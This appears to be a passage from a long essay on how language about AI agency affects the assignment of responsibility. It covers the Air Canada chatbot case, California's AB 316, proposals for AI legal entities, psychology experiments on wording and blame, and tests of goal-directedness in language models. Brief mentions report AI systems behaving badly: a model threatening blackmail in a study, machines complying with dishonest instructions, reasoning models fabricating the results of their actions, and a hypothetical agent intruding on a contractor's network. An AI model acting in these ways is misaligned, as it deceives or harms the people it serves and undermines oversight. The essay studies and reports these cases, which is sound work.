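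Legislators could avoid much of the problem by asking for facts instead of causes. Another bill before the New York legislature in 2026, the "automation displacement protection act", would partly do this. According to the National Law Review, an employer would have to describe the tasks it planned to automate and identify the vendor of the AI system. It would also have to give the affected workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining, and could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. The bill applies only where AI or other automation causes the job losses "in whole or in substantial part", so an employer could still dispute the cause. But if it filed a notice, its workers would learn nearly everything the rewriting test requires.

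### Air Canada's chatbot

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has already named the company as a defendant, so the company can't leave itself out of the explanation of what happened. It can still try to blame another party, as Air Canada did with its own chatbot.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot on Air Canada's website advised booking at the full fare and applying for a bereavement discount after the trip. Moffatt did so, but the airline refused the discount, saying that the chatbot had been wrong and that passengers had to apply before they flew. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, recounts the airline's defense before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt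 should have followed a link the chatbot had supplied to the correct policy.

In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was obviously responsible for all the information on its website and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

Air Canada's argument combined three steps that need to be distinguished. It treated part of the airline's website as separate from the airline (reification), described that part as acting on its own (personification), and held it responsible instead of the company (concealment). The argument failed because Rivers asked whose website it was. Critics who fear such language can take some comfort from that, although most people misled by a chatbot about a few hundred dollars will never go to a tribunal.

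Rivers compared the chatbot to a page of text, so he did not need to consider whether it was an agent in any sense. The comparison was good enough for a mistaken sentence about fares, but it would be strained for an AI agent that books flights, because a static page only displays what somebody wrote on it. If a company's AI agent bought the wrong ticket through steps nobody had planned, the company could fairly say that its software was not like a page. It would then need a different argument to show that it should not pay.

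### The defence that California ruled out

Since 1 January 2026, companies in California have been unable to use Air Canada's argument. Newsom signed the bill, AB 316, in October 2025, and it is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. When a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

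The three verbs cover everyone from the company that trained a model to the shop that installed it, so none of them can blame the software for the harm. The law still permits other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

Suppose a clinic uses software to decide which patients a doctor should see first, and the software sends home a man who is having a heart attack. If he sues the developer, it can argue that he would have suffered the same injury in the waiting room, or that it could not have foreseen such an error. It can also blame someone else, such as the clinic for switching off a warning. But it cannot argue that the software made the decision by itself and that nobody is therefore to blame.

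The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or someone else's fault. The final text addresses this objection by listing causation and the fault of others among the defences that remain available. Supporters stressed that the bill changed little. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the case, and the Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the argument AB 316 forbids.

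A defendant who is not allowed to blame the AI might escape liability with a similar argument, that nobody could have known what it would do. Developers often cannot predict how a trained system will respond to a particular input. But courts usually ask only whether a defendant could have foreseen harm of that general kind, and a developer of medical software can surely foresee that it will sometimes misjudge a patient. The argument is stronger when an AI agent does something quite unlike its assigned task.

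Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said in her office's press release, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, that "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". "Coaxed" strongly personifies AI. Yet Krell used it to promote a law that holds developers and users to account, so at least in her case the verb did not obscure the companies' responsibility.

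### Why the employer of an agent still pays

Critics of Air Canada's argument can reject it without denying that a chatbot is an agent. If a human clerk at the airline's desk had given Moffatt the same bad advice, Air Canada would have had to answer for it, even though the clerk would plainly have been an agent, with intentions and a conscience.

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer chose her carefully and told her not to do what she did. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery company. The driver may also be liable, but her ability to choose does not excuse the company. One reason for the rule is that a company that profits from other people's work should bear the risks of that work. Another is that the company can train and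 supervise them.

So even if a system is an agent, its owner may still be responsible for what it does. People who think trained systems are goal-directed and people who think they are elaborate tools can agree that the company should pay. Critics who worry that the word "agent" will let companies off can therefore insist on liability without denying that software can be an agent, and leave that question to be decided on the evidence.

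*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how far the law on human agents can guide the law on AI agents. Legal agency is narrower than any of the meanings discussed so far. It is a relationship in which two people consent to one acting on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software cannot consent in the way the law requires, so an AI agent is not a legal agent, however well it pursues a goal. Kolt cites legal scholars, including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis, who compare AI to an employee in order to hold companies liable for what it does.

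The comparison with employees leaves some hard questions open. An employer is usually not liable for what an employee does entirely on her own business, but it can be hard to tell when an AI agent has gone beyond its task. In Kolt's example, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which websites it may use, whether it may hire other agents, or when it must ask permission. If the agent cheats its customers, it may have exceeded these instructions or followed them in the most obvious way. A firm that hires an independent contractor also avoids liability for many of the contractor's mistakes, and a shop that rents an AI agent from a vendor may claim the same protection.

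A rejected applicant may be able to sue both the employer and the vendor of its hiring software. Goldfarb told Giella that courts were allowing claims against vendors to go forward, as in a case against Workday, but that this did not take the employer "off the hook". An applicant who hears only that "the AI turned you down" might not realise that she could sue either company.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal, will work on AI agents. People often cannot interpret an AI agent's decisions, and AI agents make too many decisions, too fast, for anyone to monitor. If the company that deploys an AI agent cannot control it, making the company pay damages will compensate the victim but may not prevent the next accident.

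### A company run by software

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, start from this difficulty and propose that the law should govern some AI agents directly. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agent and its many helpers have been using the network of a nearby defence contractor. The man barely knew what was happening, and each company whose software was involved says its own product behaved properly.

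Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification for AI. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a court can penalize the right one. That requires a way to count them, which is hard when software can copy itself.

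Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity owned by people and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and only actions bearing that certificate would count as the A-corp's. The manager could pass on limited powers to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or a supplier check whom it was dealing with. The law would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps for anything of economic importance.

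The A-corp would also own the money and computing power its AI managers needed. If it caused harm, a court could take some of these assets or dissolve the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to avoid harmful actions for that reason, whether or not they care about the law. They deny that this personifies the software. By "want" they mean only that a system behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a certain result, not that it feels anything. They and Kolt disagree about a factual question, whether AI agents will change their behaviour in response to a penalty. If an agent does not, fining its A-corp would not deter it from causing harm.

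Others object to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood at all. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Lawyers have raised the same concern. The California Judiciary Committee quotes Michael Duffy, who warned in the *Monash University Law Review* in 2023 against developments that would let those who have profited from AI avoid liability for the harm it causes. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote as an opponent, holds that the law's key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

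An A-corp would make responsibility clearer in one respect, because the man with the improved internet connection could look up who owned each of the AI systems involved, which he cannot do now. Legal personhood need not lead anyone to mistake the entity for a human being. The law has long treated companies as persons, and customers who sue an airline don't think it is human.

But companies also show why the Pope's objection is serious. Shareholders in an ordinary company usually lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does. Arbel and colleagues say that an A-corp's owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, which is a weaker standard than we apply to a delivery company whose driver runs a red light. Suppose that company replaced its drivers with drones and put each drone into its own A-corp, with a few thousand dollars in the bank.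 A pedestrian injured by a drone would know which A-corp to sue, but it could not pay. To prevent this, the law could require insurance or keep the company fully liable alongside the A-corp, and either rule would make the A-corp an additional defendant rather than a substitute for the company.

If California recognised A-corps, it would have to take particular care, because AB 316 bars a defendant from blaming an AI system but not from blaming "any other person or entity". Software is currently neither a person nor an entity, but a company could argue that a recognised A-corp was another entity, present evidence of its fault, and so revive the argument that failed for Air Canada.

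## What the wording does to readers

In the Air Canada case, the tribunal had to ask whose website had misled the passenger. People who read about AI in a newspaper don't have to ask who was responsible, and Leo Marx's claim about active verbs concerns readers like them. If he is right, people who read that a machine did something should hold the people behind it less responsible than those who read the same facts with those people as the subject of the sentence. Psychologists can test this by giving two groups the same story in different words.

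*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that readers may take ChatGPT for a speaker with intentions because the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives it the role of a speaker. The paper adds that grammar might only strengthen this impression, not cause it.

### A candle, a costume and a car

The clearest effects of wording come from stories that don't involve AI. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story in which a Mrs Smith accidentally starts a restaurant fire. About half read that "she toppled the candle" and the rest that "the candle toppled", with similar changes elsewhere in the story. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated her blame at 4.8 and the second at 4.0. The first group also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 in damage, an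 average of $935 compared with $689.

In a second experiment, students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to Mrs Smith. Those who read that she toppled the candle still made her pay 26 per cent more, so the wording affected the penalty even when the panel had already decided how much she was to blame.

The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake pulled away part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on television. Some of the 589 participants read that he "tore part of the bodice", others that "part of the bodice tore". The first group gave Timberlake 39 per cent of the blame and the second 30 per cent, with the second group assigning most of the difference to chance. The wording affected blame even among people who watched the video during the experiment. The answer form listed Timberlake, Jackson and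 chance, so wording can reduce a person's blame even when readers remember that he was there.

*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large American sample and got the same results. With Croatian students, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine.

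These readers may have treated the wording as evidence of what the writer thought. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people are more likely to make a person the subject of the sentence when they think that person caused the damage on purpose. A reader who sees "she toppled the candle" can therefore reasonably guess that the writer blames Mrs Smith. The same problem affects a figure Fausey and Boroditsky take from London's central criminal court. Between 1674 and 1913, trials ended in a guilty verdict 76 per cent of the time when the record contained "broke it" and 70 per cent when it contained "it broke". The wording may have swayed the jury, or witnesses may have said "broke it" because the defendant was plainly responsible.

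A car is more like the cotton picker than a candle is, because a car is a machine with a driver. Tara Goddard of Texas A&M University and three colleagues read 200 news articles about drivers who had hit pedestrians or cyclists, then tested the usual wording on readers in an experiment published in 2019. *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (Nira, 2020) gives examples of how they edited that wording. "A car jumped the curb" became "A driver drove over the curb", and "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car" became "A car hit and killed a pedestrian". Readers of the edited story blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more.

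This experiment comes closest of any on wording to testing concealment, since "A car jumped the curb" leaves out a person who could have steered differently. But Goddard's team made other changes at the same time, replacing "accident" with "crash" and moving the pedestrian out of the subject position (Hannigan 2021, in *Research*). In the second pair of sentences, the edited version still has the car as its subject and doesn't mention a driver. Some of the effect may therefore come from no longer opening with the victim, which has nothing to do with machines.

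Other readers got a story with crash statistics and a description of the road. They shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and were more likely to support lower speeds and redesigned streets. This does not fit Leo Marx's expectation that people become fatalistic when they see a thing as the cause. These readers blamed the road and wanted officials to change it, presumably because they knew that people design roads.

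### Five packets about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the most thorough test on descriptions of AI. They recruited 900 people in the United States without a background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person read one of five packets, each containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles. Two packets covered large language models and two covered recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch. For each topic, one packet used language that made the software sound human, and the other used plainer language. The fifth packet was openly alarming and covered catastrophic risks, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google, and an experiment in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

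Hou and colleagues changed verbs, so that a model that "thinks about the problem" in one version "processes the problem" in the other. They also changed who or what was acting, turning "the model performs a task" into "the model is used to perform a task". In the human-sounding packet on recommendation systems, the systems are "strongly influencing what you buy on Amazon". In the plain packet, "companies use them to strongly influence what you buy on Amazon". The second version follows Leo Marx's advice almost exactly, because the companies do the influencing and the software is their tool.

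Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot's wrong answer about allergies. They also said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, how much safety testing could achieve, and whether AI was good for society.

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Here the two hypotheses are that there is no effect and that there is one. Hou and colleagues treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence for the favoured hypothesis, above 10 as strong evidence, and below 3 as inconclusive.

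| Question | Human-sounding or plain wording | Before and after the alarming packet |
|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| AI system's responsibility | 7.3 for no effect | inconclusive |
| Losing control of AI | 7.1 for no effect | inconclusive |
| What safety testing can achieve | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
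| AI's effect on society | 8.2 for no effect | about 147,000 for a change |

The middle column combines the packets on both technologies. The evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence is weaker for language models alone, where it was also inconclusive on the question about losing control.

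The factor of 147,000 measures how sure we can be that opinions moved, not how far they moved. After the alarming packet, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. These are noticeable changes for a single sitting. On the same two questions, ratings after the human-sounding and plain packets differed by less than a tenth of a point.

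Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, then counted the human-sounding phrases in their descriptions. They report strong evidence that people used more such phrases after the alarming packet, but the factor they give, 2.671, is inconclusive by their own standard. Either the number or the word "strong" must be wrong, and the appendix tables do not settle which, so the result is best left aside.

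### What the packets could miss

The experiment tests personification better than it tests concealment. "The model is used to perform a task" no longer presents the model as acting by itself, but it doesn't say who uses it, so an insurer could conceal its own role with that sentence just as easily. Both versions of the language-model packet also name OpenAI and Google repeatedly. No group read several pages about "AI" that left out the firms, which is the kind of writing that worries the historians.

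The responsibility questions also listed the user, the developer and the AI system, so participants could not overlook any of them. Naming them would not by itself rule out an effect, since Fausey and Boroditsky found one when the form named Timberlake. But their readers judged the event they had just read about, while Hou's judged new cases that were worded the same for everyone. A reader might blame Amazon less for her own purchases after reading that its software influences her, and still hold a restaurant responsible for its chatbot.

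Whichever packet they read, participants on average ranked the AI system as the least responsible of the three, both before and after reading it. Most had used chatbots, and they evidently remembered that people were involved even without a plainer verb.

The questions about control are also flawed. Their instructions defined "AI system" as the system's behaviour alone, "not the intentions or decisions of its developers, operators, or organizations." Whichever packet they had read, participants therefore had to disregard the people behind the system when answering, including any companies that plain wording may have brought to mind.

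It is also unclear whether a short text could have changed these answers. The alarming packet changed some opinions within one session, but not the rankings of users and developers. The answers about control are hard to compare before and after reading because the statements differed. The first set included the mild suggestion that people may rely too much on AI, while the second included the possibility that they may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably for that reason, but it fell by only 0.14 points after the alarming packet, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 after the others. The alarming packet may therefore have made people more worried about control than the table suggests.

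Finally, these participants read for less than an hour, while people see headlines about AI every day for years. Hou and colleagues say that small effects could build up, or could matter when millions of people read the same phrases. That possibility is a reason to run a longer experiment, but it isn't evidence for the historians. A better test would leave out the list of suspects. It could describe an insurer's layoffs with either "AI" or the managers as the subject, then ask readers who could have prevented the layoffs.

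### When the AI is in the story

Two other teams asked people to judge the AI system they had just read about. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended a home cure. In the other, the program generated the recommendation, and the text described it more as the company's product.

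Petersen and Almor conclude that readers held the company less responsible when the text described the AI as acting, and they warn that such language can protect AI companies. Their numbers hardly support so firm a warning. On a scale up to 100, the company's responsibility averaged 72 (median 72) with the AI as agent and 69 (median 71) with the AI as instrument, a slight difference in the opposite direction. The effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for how much experience students said they had with AI. Both versions also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which strongly reminded readers who might be at fault.

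Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found a clearer effect. They started from a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018 after announcing that it was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to the French art collective Obvious, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused with small changes.

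In one experiment, some people read about an artist using AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The second group gave less responsibility to the human artist and more to both the AI and the technologist who had built it. They divided money in the same way. If readers judged layoffs like this, describing the AI as an agent would lead them to hold the insurer that installed a system less responsible and its vendor more responsible.

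Readers in both groups still recognised the people involved and ranked the artist first. Leo Marx's worry survives in a narrower form, since readers held the person who chose to use the machine less responsible when the AI was presented as an artist. But Epstein and colleagues changed the AI's behaviour along with the wording. The AI artist took actions that the tool did not, so readers may have been responding sensibly to different facts.

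Wording might also make people trust software too much, which is a separate worry from blame. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of eight pairs of invented products, including drones, tutoring programs and medical apps. One product in each pair was described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and participants chose the one they would trust more. When choosing for themselves, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, nearly an even split.

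The human-like wording did help in some cases, mainly with recommendation systems and personal assistants. Otherwise people mostly thought about what the product was for. One participant would sooner trust AI "to transport goods than people", a judgement based on the risk of accidents rather than the wording. Because everyone had to choose one product from each pair, the experiment can't show whether human-like wording would persuade someone who trusted neither. Still, three of its authors, Inie, Zukerman and Bender, later proposed replacing human-like terms for AI, so they had little reason to welcome finding no overall effect.

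### Cheating through a machine

People can also lose sight of their own responsibility without reading anything, just by handing a task to someone or something else. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. Participants requested more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do.

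Suppose a woman wants a larger tax refund than she is owed. If she fills in the form herself, she has to type a false number. If she tells a program to get her the largest refund it can, she may end up with the same false number without ever having to think of it as a lie. Making her the subject of the sentence would not help much, because "I asked the program to get me the largest refund" still sounds innocent.

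Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. A clerk may refuse a manager's dishonest order, and the manager largely loses that check when she gives the order to software.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people were about as generous and cooperative towards a language model whether somebody had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation improved behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an older experiment without machines,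 in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to pick the agent who would give away least. People were therefore tempted to let someone else do the unpleasant part before AI existed, and how far they give in to that temptation depends on the task.

The historians fear that responsibility disappears when events are described, whereas in Köbis's experiments it had already weakened when people gave the instruction. If an insurer's claims director tells a vendor to "bring down the cost of claims" and the software then rejects valid ones, a newspaper can name her, the vendor and the product and still leave out the most important facts, which are what she told the vendor and whether she checked what the software did with the instruction.

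## What makes something an agent

The historians want firms and states as the subjects of sentences, but "Google" and "the state" are abstractions too. An engineer who argued against a decision at Google might complain that "Google decided" hides her and her colleagues as much as "technology decided" would. If the historians accept the first phrase but reject the second, they need a reason.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit supply one in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an organisation is an agent if it forms aims and beliefs and acts on them as a whole. What it believes can also differ from what most of its members believe. Suppose an insurer's three directors agree to buy claims software only if it is both accurate and cheaper than the clerks:

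| Director | Is it accurate? | Is it cheaper? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each director is consistent, the majority votes conflict. If the insurer follows the majority on every question, it accepts both reasons for buying the software and then refuses to buy it. To act sensibly, it needs a different procedure. The board could vote only on the two reasons and let the result settle the purchase. The insurer would then have decided to buy the software even though two of its three directors would have turned it down.

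"Technology", "the market" and "AI" as a mass noun have no procedure for deciding anything, so they cannot be agents in this sense.

An organisation can also be responsible for what it does. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups bear responsibility beyond that of their members. If the insurer's software rejects valid claims, directors B and C can truthfully say that they opposed it, and A can truthfully say that one vote did not decide the matter. Holding the company responsible fills the gap in responsibility that these defences leave.

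Some philosophers doubt that group agents exist. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) takes up this question and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions. If the doubters are right, "the insurer decided" is shorthand for what three directors did under certain rules. The shorthand is still useful because anyone can find out who the directors are.

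In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) treats both companies and some AI systems as non-human, goal-directed agents that can make a difference to society. A company has no brain, so someone who accepts it as an agent can't reject a program merely because it lacks one. But the program still has to pass some test for agency, and it is hard to say when something without a brain has aims or beliefs.

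### Predicting what a system will do

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to settle what makes something an agent by looking at how we predict its behaviour. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to do this. We can use physics, we can assume that the thing works as its maker designed it to, as we do with an alarm clock, or we can suppose that it has certain beliefs and desires and work out what it would sensibly do. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance, and he thinks we are justified in crediting a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

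We have no reason to take the intentional stance toward a mechanical cotton picker. Someone who knows how its spindles work learns nothing more by supposing that it wants cotton, and would wrongly predict what it does in an empty field if they relied on that supposition. With a thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is 18" gives the right prediction, but so does "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees".

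The stance is much more useful for a firm. When a petrol station cuts its price, people can predict that the one across the road will soon do the same, without knowing who sets the price there. The stance is also useful for an AI agent that handles refunds. If a customer forgets to give her order number, we might expect the agent to search for her email address instead. Nobody could predict that by inspecting the weights, and no programmer wrote a rule for it.

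The usefulness of the intentional stance depends partly on how much the observer already knows. For someone who has never seen a thermostat, beliefs and desires may be the best available explanation of what it does. The stance can also make an object look like an agent when it produces a useful result by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so does what something that wanted to stop the water would do.

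### Changing what an action leads to

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock blocking a water pipe doesn't fit this definition, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it was and the water would flow past. A firm would probably charge less if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, so it does count as an agent.

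The paper illustrates the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. Going right gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent, so a mouse that wants cheese should learn to go right. The experimenters then put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If it starts going left, it was going right because of the cheese. They could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and it should again reverse its choice. Changing the odds for a single trial without warning would be an unfair test, because the mouse couldn't know about the change.

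The same method can distinguish an aim from a means. Suppose the experimenters start giving the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If changes to the ice then no longer affect its choices, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The test can reveal an aim that nobody intended. Some researchers feared that a system recommending articles would push people towards extreme opinions, because their clicks would then be easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers build that model from records of past clicks, a change in how articles alter people's opinions will also change what the system recommends. By their definition, the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

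A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the cotton picker. If growers had found leaves more valuable than cotton, the spindles would have kept pulling cotton, but International Harvester would have designed another machine. For simple devices, then, the test leads back to the people behind them, whom Leo Marx wanted sentences about technology to name.

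Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers fix the weights when training ends, so the finished system keeps doing what worked during training, even if its environment changes. On their account, the agent is the training process, because it would have produced a different system in a different environment.

This verdict suits a program trained to play one game, but it suits a language model less well. A user can tell the model in one sentence that the refund button now charges the customer, and the model may then stop pressing it without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell people about such a change in ordinary language. This is now true of some software as well.

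### Putting a number on it

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a matter of degree, based on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps to predict behaviour. They first choose a possible aim, such as getting cheese. For each level of success at it, they then construct a model of behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The score shows how much better the best of these models predicts the system than random guessing does:

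G = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

*d* is what the system does in situation *s*, *n* is the number of options it has, and π′ is one of the models. Σ sums over the decisions if there are several, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The result is in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

In their example, a mouse starts between two squares and can see which one holds the cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be in either. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's own score is the difference, about 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores about 0.69, the most possible with two options,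 and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A single move at 0.19 nats is weak evidence of an aim, but after twenty such moves the odds typically favour the cheese-seeking model over the random one by more than 40 to 1.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of what a traveller was after than reaching a hard one, because more routes lead to it. MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible route across a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, and between 16 and 19 when it covered three or four squares.

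The measure gives some odd results. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the score reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it. A thermostat in an ordinary room scores close to the maximum, and it would still do so if someone swapped the heater for a cooler and it made a cold room colder every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would give this thermostat a negative score. They also concede that their measure may not carry over to new conditions, where Kenton's intervention does better.

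The result also depends on which aim the researcher thinks of testing. A program that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score for the aim of giving that answer. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how far a language model aims at the text it writes. It makes more sense to choose something the text affects, such as whether the customer gets her refund.

The table applies the three criteria to four cases. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, the firm and the trained system; most of the other entries come from applying the definitions.

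| | Does it help to assume beliefs and desires? | Would it act differently if its actions had other effects? | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton picker | no | no, but its makers would | 0, since the spindles have only one thing to do |
| Thermostat | a little | no, but its designers would | near the maximum in an ordinary room |
| Firm | yes | yes, if it learns of the change | hard to calculate, since nobody can rerun a market |
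| Trained system | often | usually not once its weights are fixed, but a language model may if the prompt describes the change | depends on the system and the aim |

The cotton picker meets none of the criteria for agency, while the firm does well on all those that can be checked. Trained systems vary too much to be judged as a group, so researchers have to test particular models.

### Tests on language models

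A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these two causes. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had to build towers from three to five imaginary blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every reading contained a random error of around 10 per cent.

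They also had each model measure a single block as its only task, to find out how accurately it could measure. From this they calculated how tall a tower it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. A model's score is the height it gains over random building, divided by the height it would gain if it built that calculated tower. For example, if random towers average 15 centimetres and a model reaches 17 when it could have reached 18 by making full use of its measuring skill, its score is two thirds.

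Most of the models fell short of full marks, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and moved on, even though it had written that it should probably take more readings. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make up the shortfall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

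These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the results of their own actions. A low score does not show that a model has no aims. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block ten times.

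Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, varied the surroundings more systematically. They had one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, choosing one move at a time from a text map. The model did about equally well when they rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was evidently responding to the goal's location rather than just repeating a learned habit such as moving right.

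One variation comes close to Kenton's intervention. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key to open it. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. Its behaviour therefore depended largely, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. Even without the door, three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

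They also trained a small separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity, and it identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. The reconstruction captured the model's approximate position and destination better than the details of the walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. These mistakes look like attempts to reach the destination using an inaccurate map.

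This evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the model uses such a map to choose its moves. The real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did, and altering the activity in any single layer did not change the model's behavior. One small model on a grid is also very different from an AI agent with access to a shop's payment system.

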